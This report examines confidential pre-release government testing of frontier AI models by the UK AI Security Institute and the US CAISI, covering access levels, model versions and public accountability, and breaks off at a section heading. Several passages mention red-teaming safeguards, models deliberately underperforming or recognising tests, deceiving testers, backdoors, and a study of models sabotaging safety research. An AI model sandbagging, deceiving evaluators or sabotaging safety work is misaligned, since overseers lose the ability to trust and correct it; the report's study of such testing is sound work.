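# Confidential government testing of AI models before release, and whether it can replace public scrutiny

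## Who tests AI models for governments before release, and on what terms

AI companies can let government experts test a new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre in the US Department of Commerce, lead this work. Companies take part voluntarily, and much of what they and the testers share is confidential.

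The question is whether confidential government testing can replace public scrutiny, in which outsiders can read, check and dispute the methods and findings. A confidential test might catch the faults that outside critics would have caught, but earlier. It might also give a release the appearance of official approval, which outsiders couldn't verify.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though there is no exact test for which models qualify. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year of work, explains that the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. One way to identify such a system in advance is by the amount of computation used to train it, since models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The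 institute conceded that this approach could miss other systems that pose a risk.

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and monitor for abuse. These safeguards limit what a model does for users, but much of the underlying ability remains available to anyone who gets past them. Testers therefore want to know how hard the safeguards are to defeat and what the model could do without them. To measure what it could do, they need a reduced-safeguard version, in which the developer has weakened or removed the safeguards.

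An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or safeguards. AISI relies heavily on a format from hacking contests, in which testers hide a string of text, the "flag", inside a target computer system and the model has to find it. Scoring is easy to automate because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. To put a score in context, AISI gives the same kind of task to people (experts or beginners, depending on the threat) or compares the result with those of other leading models.

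A system card, which the developer writes and publishes with a model, describes the model's tests and risks. It is often where outsiders learn that a government institute tested the model.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose that a few weeks before releasing a model, a developer gives the institute access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The checkpoint may differ from the version that is later released. The access window is the time between the testers' first use of the model and its release. Every later step has to fit within this window for the results to influence the release.

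The testers first decide which harms to look for. In its first year, AISI concentrated on help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, models acting on their own in ways that might limit human oversight, effects such as the manipulation of people's beliefs, and the strength of safeguards. For each, it tries to write down how a model's ability could lead to real-world harm, and it designs the test around that pathway. A test of whether a model could help a novice attacker, for instance, should use questions like those a novice would ask, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded sessions with novices.

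Next, the testers run quick automated tests. In some, the model answers large sets of questions, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts in the field. Others give the model software tools and a task with many steps. This round takes a few days, or one to two weeks including time to check and write up the results. The tests are broad but have low accuracy, and AISI staff warn against making strong claims from automated testing alone.

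If the results are worrying or surprising, the staff run a second round of one to two weeks, in which they try by hand to draw out more of the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. They reword prompts, give the model extra training on the task, attack the safeguards, or build software around it that lets it search the internet and manage files. A third round, for big jumps in ability, can take several more weeks. It includes full red-teaming, where specialists spend long sessions probing the model, and sometimes a study comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

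AISI described these three rounds as a pilot and an ideal, so some models may not go through all of them. Run one after another, the rounds would take a month or more. AISI staff also wrote, about their early work, that they had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. This matters for interpreting any such test. If testers get dangerous help from a model, it clearly has the ability, but if they don't, the model may lack the ability or the testers may have run out of time or ideas.

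The last step is feedback to the developer. Testers might report a specific attack that defeats the safeguards, or a subject on which the model goes along with openly harmful requests, and the developer can then fix the weakness. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister for science and technology, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI also recommends ways to reduce risks and that its testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities (his answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The feedback is advisory and there is no pass mark. The AISI staff judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

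A case from December 2026 includes most of these stages. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's barriers against cyberattacks. The model solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. Staff had expected the test to last them for months. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter protections against high-risk cyber help. AISI published its findings about two weeks after the model went on sale, shortly after sharing them with the prime minister.

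### The two institutes

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. In November 2023 he announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government was still concerned about the models themselves after the name change. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, wrote to Parliament that year that risks might come from the models and not only from malicious people misusing them.

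The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate regulator, and has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as dependent on developers' goodwill. US government intervention can also interrupt its access, as in autumn 2026, when AISI lost early access to models for 17 days after a White House request to the companies. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

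The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, traces to a 2023 executive order under President Biden. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a break with over-regulation. FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the center's main role was more or less the same, including voluntary agreements with companies and evaluations of their models.

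In autumn 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The older name, CAISI, is still easier to follow through the documents of 2025 and 2026.

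CAISI's remit is wider than AISI's in that it includes some trade and foreign policy. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page, lists duties that include evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing rival countries' systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre is also the industry's primary point of contact in the US government. A company that brings its model to CAISI is therefore tested by an office that must both look for dangers in the product and defend American products abroad. These two duties don't make a test result wrong, but they give outsiders a reason to want to see it.

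The two institutes have had a memorandum of understanding since 2024 to share research and test models together. Joint testing had begun by the end of AISI's first year. Other governments have followed, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten more countries, including France and Japan.

### Money and staff

In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Transformer used a figure of $15 million for CAISI because it included half of a $10 million federal loan that CAISI received for two years. The two ratios therefore imply similar British budgets, about $80 million and almost $90 million.

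The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. On top of this, the British government announced an extra £120 million for it in its autumn 2026 Budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. CAISI's funding, by contrast, has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported on a bill that would raise it to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the job needs closer to $100 million.

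These sums affect what kind of testing each institute can do. Automated tests cost little to repeat, but red-teaming and studies with human volunteers need skilled people, whom both governments have to hire in competition with the companies they test. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer also found that the system cards OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable each credit several vulnerabilities to AISI and none to CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because developers choose what to include in a system card, and CAISI's findings may have gone to other agencies or stayed classified.

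CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. By November, the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, and two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

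### The American agreements

The US institute announced its first research and testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the scheme to five leading American developers. The two older agreements continued on revised terms that reflected the Trump administration's priorities.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the official account of the new deals, which provide for evaluation before public release, further assessment afterward, and joint research. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and regularly give feedback through a task force on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

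The agreements also support testing in classified environments. *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (Nextgov, 2026) states that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST's wording only makes this possible, and according to its page, the centre leads on unclassified evaluations. The distinction matters because secrecy law restricts disclosure of findings from classified tests, while findings from unclassified tests may stay private only because the parties prefer it.

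By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That total may also include evaluations done after release, though it is often used to show the scale of pre-release testing. NIST gives the number after a sentence about assessments both before and after release, and doesn't break it down or list the models.

Participation is voluntary throughout, and Transformer points out that a developer that signs still has no legal duty to act on what CAISI finds. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also made participation voluntary in the framework it finalised in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities.

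In May 2026, NIST announced the three contracts in a summary of a few paragraphs and did not publish their texts. Even less is public about the revised deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), but the announcement did not include those memoranda. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and in June they also had it stop publishing its assessments of models.

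AISI has been more open about its method. Its staff's account of their first year describes the rounds of testing and how long each takes. NIST's summary of the American agreements shows that developers hand over models early, often with the safeguards off. It does not specify how long testers have access, whether developers must supply the version they plan to release, or who decides what the public may learn from the results.

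## What scrutiny requires, and when private testing could replace it

Whether these gaps matter depends on what public scrutiny would otherwise do. Scrutiny of an AI model requires five things. Someone examines the model and how the developer has handled its risks. They judge what they find without the developer influencing their conclusion. Other people can check and correct that conclusion. Someone reports it to the people who bear the risk or can act on it. Finally, the developer faces consequences, ranging from embarrassment to a ban.

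Most of this list comes from the study of public institutions. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an "actor", which has to explain and justify its conduct, and a "forum", which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen and audit offices usually can't punish anyone. They expose waste or mismanagement, and a parliament puts pressure on the minister responsible. An institute without legal powers, such as AISI or CAISI, can therefore still carry out scrutiny, as long as somebody else can act on its findings. Participation can also be voluntary, since Bovens counts a voluntary audit as an obligation that an organisation imposes on itself.

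Bovens's criteria don't cover mistakes by the forum, so correction has to be listed separately. Testers will sometimes raise false alarms or miss real dangers, and someone has to be able to catch both kinds of error.

Government testing also involves two relationships of this kind. The developer answers to the institute, and the institute answers to ministers, Parliament and the public. Confidentiality can leave the developer fully answerable to the institute while making it hard for anyone to question the institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AISI's accountability as "adequate" because of its published reports, its open-source testing software and oversight by a parliamentary committee. But if a company refuses early access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

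### Transparency, assurance and regulation

Transparency means making information available. Bovens treats it as only a precondition for accountability, because information can be public without any particular body having to examine it. A developer that publishes a long system card nobody questions has been transparent without being scrutinized.

Assurance is meant to build confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of companies in that industry body, presents outside assessment as a way to confirm developers' safety claims or build confidence in them. Scrutiny may leave everyone less confident, though in practice it overlaps with assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the top level, auditors could rule out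 serious deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the bottom level and describes the upper two as not yet feasible.

Regulation consists of binding rules and the power to enforce them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluator's findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", leaving regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them. Brundage and colleagues say that audits can't replace regulation, partly because auditors need meaningful standards to audit against.

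### The early case for expert scrutiny

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed several safety standards for frontier models, including scrutiny by outside experts. Its authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted outsiders to examine models, especially before release, to complement the developer's own tests and support public accountability.

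They required that the experts have practice in drawing abilities out of new models, enough access to test under realistic conditions, and enough money and time to avoid a shallow audit, which can create false assurance. Since developers keep changing models after release, the experts should be able to check a proposed change before it takes effect. The results should be public or go to "an appropriate regulator", with care taken to protect privacy, trade secrets and dangerous information.

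The 2023 argument did allow for private reporting, but it came with proposals for regulators who could punish companies or license their models. A private report to such a regulator can have immediate consequences. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power, so the argument gives only limited support to a system in which private reports go to an adviser.

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, went into more detail. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) They used "external scrutiny" for the involvement of people outside the developer in producing and distributing information about its models. Their six requirements form the acronym ASPIRE:

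- Access: scrutinisers need the underlying model, related models, the parts of the finished product and background information, and they need to be able to train the model further. Wider access makes it more likely that the model or the methods behind it will leak.
- Searching attitude: standard tests are easy to repeat but also easy to game, as when Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only under test. Scrutinisers should try to break the model and look for abilities nobody has thought of.
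- Proportionality: riskier models deserve more scrutiny, just as a new aircraft design gets a closer look than a change to an old one.
- Independence: the developer has to give up some control over who the scrutinisers are and how they earn their pay, what they study, what access they get, and what happens to the results.
- Resources: scrutinisers need money, computing power and time. The authors recommended at least six months before release, about as long as GPT-4 had received.
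- Expertise: no single team knows enough, and in some fields, such as biological weapons, the knowledge may exist only in a few government bodies.

The independence requirement bars developers from deciding who may hear the results, but it doesn't require scrutinisers to publish everything. A government could therefore meet it while withholding a recipe for a weapon, but a company with a veto over its testers' reports would not meet it.

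They also warned that bad scrutiny could be worse than useless if it created a false sense of security. Their example was Enron, the energy company whose outside auditors failed to report its fraud. The auditors weren't independent of Enron's managers and had reasons not to criticise them. The committee overseeing the auditors also lacked expertise and resources.

In later work, Brundage and colleagues, including Anderljung, argue that public information can't be enough because many safety details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They expect public information to become even less informative as systems grow more complex. Companies may run some systems only internally and publish less to avoid helping attackers, and a capable model might deceive its testers or deliberately underperform. They propose that auditors study confidential material and publish their conclusions,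 so even their case for confidential review includes a public report.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, put more weight on control. They define independent evaluators as people who can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. Evaluators must also be able to repeat the tests and continue the work over time. The paper examined three joint exercises by government AI institutes and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. A government institute can therefore put its name to a joint test without having been able to check the results.

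*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on what outside assessments should cover, how to disclose their results, or how to act on them.

### Five premises of the substitution claim

The substitution claim is that confidential expert testing can do what public scrutiny would do. It holds in full only if all of the following are true:

1. The testers see at least what matters: the right model, with enough information and time to study it.
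2. They judge it independently.
3. They find the serious hazards.
4. Their findings change what the developer releases.
5. The public has grounds to believe the first four.

If any one of these five premises is false, private testing leaves part of the work of public scrutiny undone. For example, testers with perfect access but no influence over the release can't protect the public from the dangers they find. Requiring all five premises is demanding even if each usually holds. If each held in nine tests out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together in only about six out of ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In practice, the premises aren't independent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that wider access makes tests more rigorous and gives governments and customers more reason to trust them, so better access could make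 several premises more likely to hold at once.

Testing can still be worth doing when a premise fails. Testers with too little access may find a real danger, but they can't vouch for what they didn't see. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company can't improve its report by withholding material. When testers depend on a developer's goodwill, an alarming finding remains credible because they had a reason to soften it, but a clean result is much weaker evidence. If testers miss some hazards, the developer can still fix the ones they found. And if the release goes ahead unchanged, ministers at least learn about the risks beforehand and can warn banks or hospitals.

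The premise about public belief is different, because a model can be safe even if no one outside has reason to think so. Outsiders still need grounds for confidence, because testing can deteriorate. An institute may lose staff or access, or start going easy on the companies, and without those grounds outsiders would have no way to notice the change.

It would be unfair to hold confidential testing to a standard that public scrutiny doesn't meet. Academics and journalists miss hazards too, and they usually start after release, when someone may already have misused the model. "The serious hazards" should therefore mean those that outsiders would have caught early enough to matter. Confidential testers start earlier and often have a version with reduced safeguards, but there are more outsiders. *Frontier AI Regulation* noted that a wide release exposes a model to many more users and tools, which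 can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

### Three invented cases

Suppose that a government institute tests three models in confidence, each a few weeks before release.

Testers find that wording questions a certain way gets one model to explain how to make a toxin. The developer retrains the model, the testers confirm that this wording no longer works, and nobody ever mentions the flaw in public.

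With another model, the testers correctly conclude that a patient attacker could get past the filters. The developer replies that its account monitoring would catch the attacker, and it releases the model unchanged.

Testers might examine a checkpoint of a model and find nothing alarming. The developer might then train the model for three more weeks, making it much better at breaking into computers, and release that version.

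| Part of scrutiny | Flaw fixed, never disclosed | Flaw disputed, model released | Flaw missed in the wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Yes | Yes | Only at the earlier version |
| Independent judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes, but of the earlier version |
| Correction by others | No | No; the developer has the last word | Only after release |
| Reporting | To the developer only | To the developer only | To the developer only |
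| Consequences | The developer fixes the flaw | None | None |

The toxin case is the best one for confidentiality. If a student had found the trick after release, instructions might have spread before the developer could react. Brundage and colleagues report that such fixes do happen, crediting testing by AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release. But the public has no grounds for believing that a confidential fix worked, since outsiders can't check whether the retraining removed the weakness or only blocked one phrasing. Other developers may also have the same flaw and never hear of it unless the testers tell them privately.

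In the dispute over the filters, the developer might have been right. It knows its monitoring better than the testers do, and a good process would let it correct them. The problem is that the developer also settles the dispute, even though it has the most to gain from the release. Other specialists could repeat the attack with the monitoring switched on if the finding were public, or at least shared with them. Developers' policies don't necessarily provide for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy a score of 50% on replication, because Anthropic promised to publish evaluation material but didn't require any third party to reproduce the results. Kalkar and colleagues would send such disputes to a separate panel of evaluators and keep unresolved ones visible in the record. Even a private record could later be used in court as evidence that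 the developer knew of the problem.

The last case is the most misleading, because everyone may have acted honestly. The testers' report is accurate, but it describes a model that the public never receives. If the developer announces that the institute found nothing alarming, readers will naturally assume that this refers to the product. Public scrutiny does better here because outsiders examine the model that people are using, although they do so late. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a named version and require a fresh review after an update. Publishing just the version name would let outsiders spot the mismatch without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

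### Replacement or addition

A more modest claim is that confidential government testing adds to public scrutiny. It does if the institutes' access comes on top of what academics and journalists get. But if developers give those outsiders less access because a government has already tested the model, the testing replaces some public scrutiny. A company could cut off outside researchers in this way even if the government's tests were too poor to replace their work.

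The 2023 proposals assumed that private testing would complement public scrutiny. The ASPIRE paper counted government agencies, academics, nonprofits and private companies as scrutinisers, and recommended that several teams compete to find flaws in the same model. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading AI companies should have outside audits and red-teaming, and 84% agreed that they should give independent researchers access to released models, so most evidently supported both.

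NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes that includes the British and American ones, also calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The AI Security Institute describes the network's guidance as support for these evaluators.

There is also a practical reason to want both, because expertise is unevenly spread. Governments may have rare knowledge of weapons, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators seldom have the specialist knowledge to design good tests for other consequential subjects. (The paper offers its own method for filling the gap, so it has an interest in there being one.)

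Confidential testing could displace public scrutiny without anyone intending it. *Expanding External Access* warns that admitting more testers could strain a company's staff, and a team that has spent weeks helping a government institute may have little time for a university. Each extra group also adds some risk of a leak. The effect on journalists would be less direct. They depend on experts who can speak freely, and an academic who joins a confidential testing programme may no longer be able to.

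The evidence doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026, more than two years after AISI's launch, that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. That finding is consistent with government testing having crowded out other testers, but also with outsiders never having had private access. A better test would compare the groups that each developer admitted before and after it signed a government agreement, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

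Independent evaluators working inside AI companies could complement government testing. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators in with privileges like those of employees, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Government testing hadn't stopped the companies from opening up to others. But the evaluators need the companies' agreement, and Kalkar and colleagues report tensions over what the evaluators may publish. Academics and journalists without such an arrangement still have to wait for the public release.

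## What the testers are given: model version, information and time

Government testers can examine a model before its public release, but the developer decides what they get. It might give them the finished model or an earlier version, with the safeguards on or off, and explain in detail how it built the model or say very little. A clean test result means something different in each case. Confidential testing can replace public scrutiny only if the testers get the right model and enough information and time to study it.

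### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides what testers receive into access to the model, information about the model, and time, since a developer can give testers plenty of one but little of another.

Testers' access to a model ranges from "black-box" to "white-box". With black-box access, they send the model prompts and read its responses, but can't look inside it. The developer can still give them more than an ordinary user gets by supplying a version with reduced safeguards, switching off the filters, or revealing the model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before its final answer.

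With grey-box access, testers can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. White-box testers can watch the model's internal signals as it works, and change them to see what happens.

A developer can give testers information about the training data, the setup in which customers will use the model, its own tests, and the safeguards. It might, for example, give only yes-or-no assurances about its own tests, or it might share full reports and transcripts. Testers' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days.

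The paper combines these into three levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including reduced-safeguard versions and reasoning traces | Topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Settings for running the model, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
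| AL3 | Internal signals, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls that period appropriate for most evaluations. Even the lowest level would have given many outside testers more time, since they were getting days instead of weeks when the paper came out in January 2026. The paper found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. Companies had done better on access to the model itself, and had sometimes let testers train it further or see its token probabilities. No outside tester had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the underlying files private.

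The paper is based on public documents and notes that actual access may differ. This matters for AISI and CAISI because their terms are mostly private, so they may have had better access than outsiders can tell.

More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. If a model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, testers who can only send prompts would struggle to find it even with the whole training dataset. Testers also need more time to use deeper access, and a team with four days won't get through a thousand pages of internal reports.

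Developers have reasons to limit what they give testers. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a version with reduced safeguards would be valuable to a criminal who stole it. Supervising testers also takes staff time. The paper responds that companies can keep the model on their own servers, let accounts expire automatically, and have testers read sensitive documents on site, much as other industries do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) restricts knowledge of each test to a named list of staff and uses code names for companies and testing exercises. Even so, AISI reported in October 2026 that it had changed the security of its evaluations and still had work to do, so developers' caution is at least partly justified.

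### What each version shows and hides

Testers given the shipped model, the version people will use, can see whether it refuses dangerous requests and how hard it is to trick. But if it refuses every question about nerve agents, they can't tell whether it could give accurate answers to someone who later gets past the refusals.

Even the shipped model is only part of a product. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model from a system, which adds an interface, data, filters and a setting in which people use it. The same model can carry different risks in different systems. It is less dangerous in a chatbot that can only talk than in a system that lets it control a computer, so testers need to know which tools customers will be able to connect.

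Testers can see much more of what a model can do when its safeguards are reduced. The AI Security Institute calls access to a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the training to refuse harmful ones, essential for judging how much risk a system could pose. Testing that version alone does not show whether the safeguards work. The institute also asked for the version that the developer will deploy and the ability to turn the safeguards on and off and train the model further.

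An early checkpoint gives testers more time before the release. If they get several checkpoints, they can also see how fast an ability is growing. But they can't see the effect of later training, when developers often teach a model to use tools or work through long tasks.

White-box access can reveal things that don't show up in a model's answers. For example, its internal signals could show that it is underperforming on purpose during a test. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose files anyone can download, so nobody knows how well they'd work on the leading closed models. Looking inside the model also wouldn't help testers judge the rest of the product, such as whether the company's staff would notice a customer preparing an attack.

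### Testing before and after safeguards

The shipped and reduced-safeguard versions are most useful together. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that companies should test a model both before and after they add safeguards ("mitigations"), and report both results. They worked through four possible outcomes:

- The model has no dangerous abilities and reliably refuses dangerous requests. It's probably safe to release, even if someone defeats the safeguards.
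- It has no dangerous abilities but often goes along with dangerous requests. The developer might still release it, but needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model.
- It has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them. The developer might offer it through its own servers with restrictions, but has to keep anyone from stealing or retraining it.
- It has dangerous abilities and often goes along with dangerous requests. The developer shouldn't release it in any form without stronger safeguards.

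A tester with only the shipped model would see the same refusals from a harmless model as from a dangerous one with good safeguards. With only the reduced-safeguard version, the tester could spot dangerous abilities but wouldn't know whether the shipped model's safeguards would block their use. Testing only one version could therefore lead to the wrong decision about release.

Testing a model without safeguards estimates the worst an attacker could do with it, but testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do. Testing it with safeguards gives only a lower bound on the harm, because attackers keep inventing new ways around the safeguards.

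"Before" is also hard to define in practice. A developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a finished model without safeguards may never have existed. The developer then has to make one for the tests. Bowen and colleagues found that companies used loose terms for such versions, and that a model Meta described as "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Testers should therefore measure how often the version they receive refuses, and not rely on its name.

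A review of the field in early 2025 found that OpenAI's report on its o1 model compared results before and after safeguards. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic had published results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only from a "low-refusal" version. Outside testers, including AISI, had mostly assessed models with the safeguards on.

This has since improved. By May 2026, American developers were "frequently" giving CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and AISI later tested an OpenAI model without its public barriers against cyberattacks, as TRT Haber reported. Testers outside government have had similar access. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, received both the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

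The case for reporting what a model can do before and after safeguards are added doesn't require publishing all the results. A company that published everything its model could do without safeguards might show attackers which model was worth the effort of attacking. Bowen and colleagues would have companies disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, with a minimum standard for what they tell the public, such as whether the model crossed a stated danger threshold. This gives a confidential institute a clear role, though they proposed making the disclosure mandatory.

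### When testers get a different version

Testers and the public don't always get the same model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at AISI, describes a test of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. One was "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview", a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Because the paper names the snapshot, readers can see that the results might not carry over exactly to the released model.

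In an older case, Google gave outside groups black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen's collection of what companies have published about testing. Google later updated the model, so anyone relying on those tests would need to know which version they were using.

According to Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's tests often covered earlier versions of its models rather than the final ones. Borgmann's summary is a few lines on a personal website, so it's weak evidence of how often this happened. OpenAI has allowed testing of a final version at least once, when it gave METR access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

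In all these cases, the developer controlled which version the testers received. That doesn't mean it was trying to mislead anyone, because a developer that finishes training a few days before the release can either give testers the final version for those few days or give them an unfinished one for longer. *Expanding External Access* makes the same point about the European 20-day period, during which a model may change so much that the test results no longer apply to the released version.

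AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar to the one the developer will release. Its staff said that how to define "similar" precisely, and how to check that the results carry over to the released model, are open scientific questions. A sensible compromise would be to run the slow tests on the proxy and repeat a few of them on the final version.

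A version with reduced safeguards will usually look more dangerous than the product, so a clean result from it is reassuring. A clean result from an early checkpoint is much less reassuring, because a model whose training isn't finished will often look less capable than the product. If an early checkpoint does something alarming, however, the developer has good reason to worry about the final model.

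Testers usually access the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers. Unless they can inspect the model's files, they have to trust the developer to tell them which version they are testing.

### What testers can't tell from the answers

A model might fail a question about making a dangerous virus for several reasons, which carry different risks even though the answer looks the same. The model might lack the knowledge. The developer's standing instructions to it, called the system prompt, might steer it away from the subject. The model might have recognised a test and held back. Or the developer might have removed virology papers from the training data, in which case someone with access to the model could restore the ability by training it on them.

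Reasoning traces can show whether the model tried to solve the problem, decided to refuse, or noticed that it was in a test. METR had the raw traces for GPT-5.6 Sol. Traces aren't fully reliable, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

Details of a model's training also help testers interpret high scores and good behaviour. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. Similarly, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but warned that the model may have recognised the tests. Information about the training would help testers judge whether the model had become more honest or had only learned what such tests look like. According to *Expanding External Access*, no frontier company appeared to have given outsiders more than basic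 information about its training data.

Testers could partly fill the gap by asking the developer. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it supplied updated written answers to a questionnaire about risk. Such statements put the company on record, and it may face consequences if they prove false. But METR couldn't check the assurance without seeing the internal results.

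Government institutes have had more help in at least one area, the testing of safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how they worked, their known weaknesses, and the scores that the filters assigned to prompts. With the scores, testers can see how close an attack came to getting through, so they can improve it quickly without guessing. Ordinary outside researchers would need far more attempts to find the same weakness.

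AISI also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, before and during its work, and the results of their internal evaluations for comparison. It doesn't want to reveal its full methods to the developer, and it seeks guarantees that the company won't log its prompts. Some of the secrecy around government testing therefore protects the tests, which would lose their value if the company trained its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

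### How long testers get

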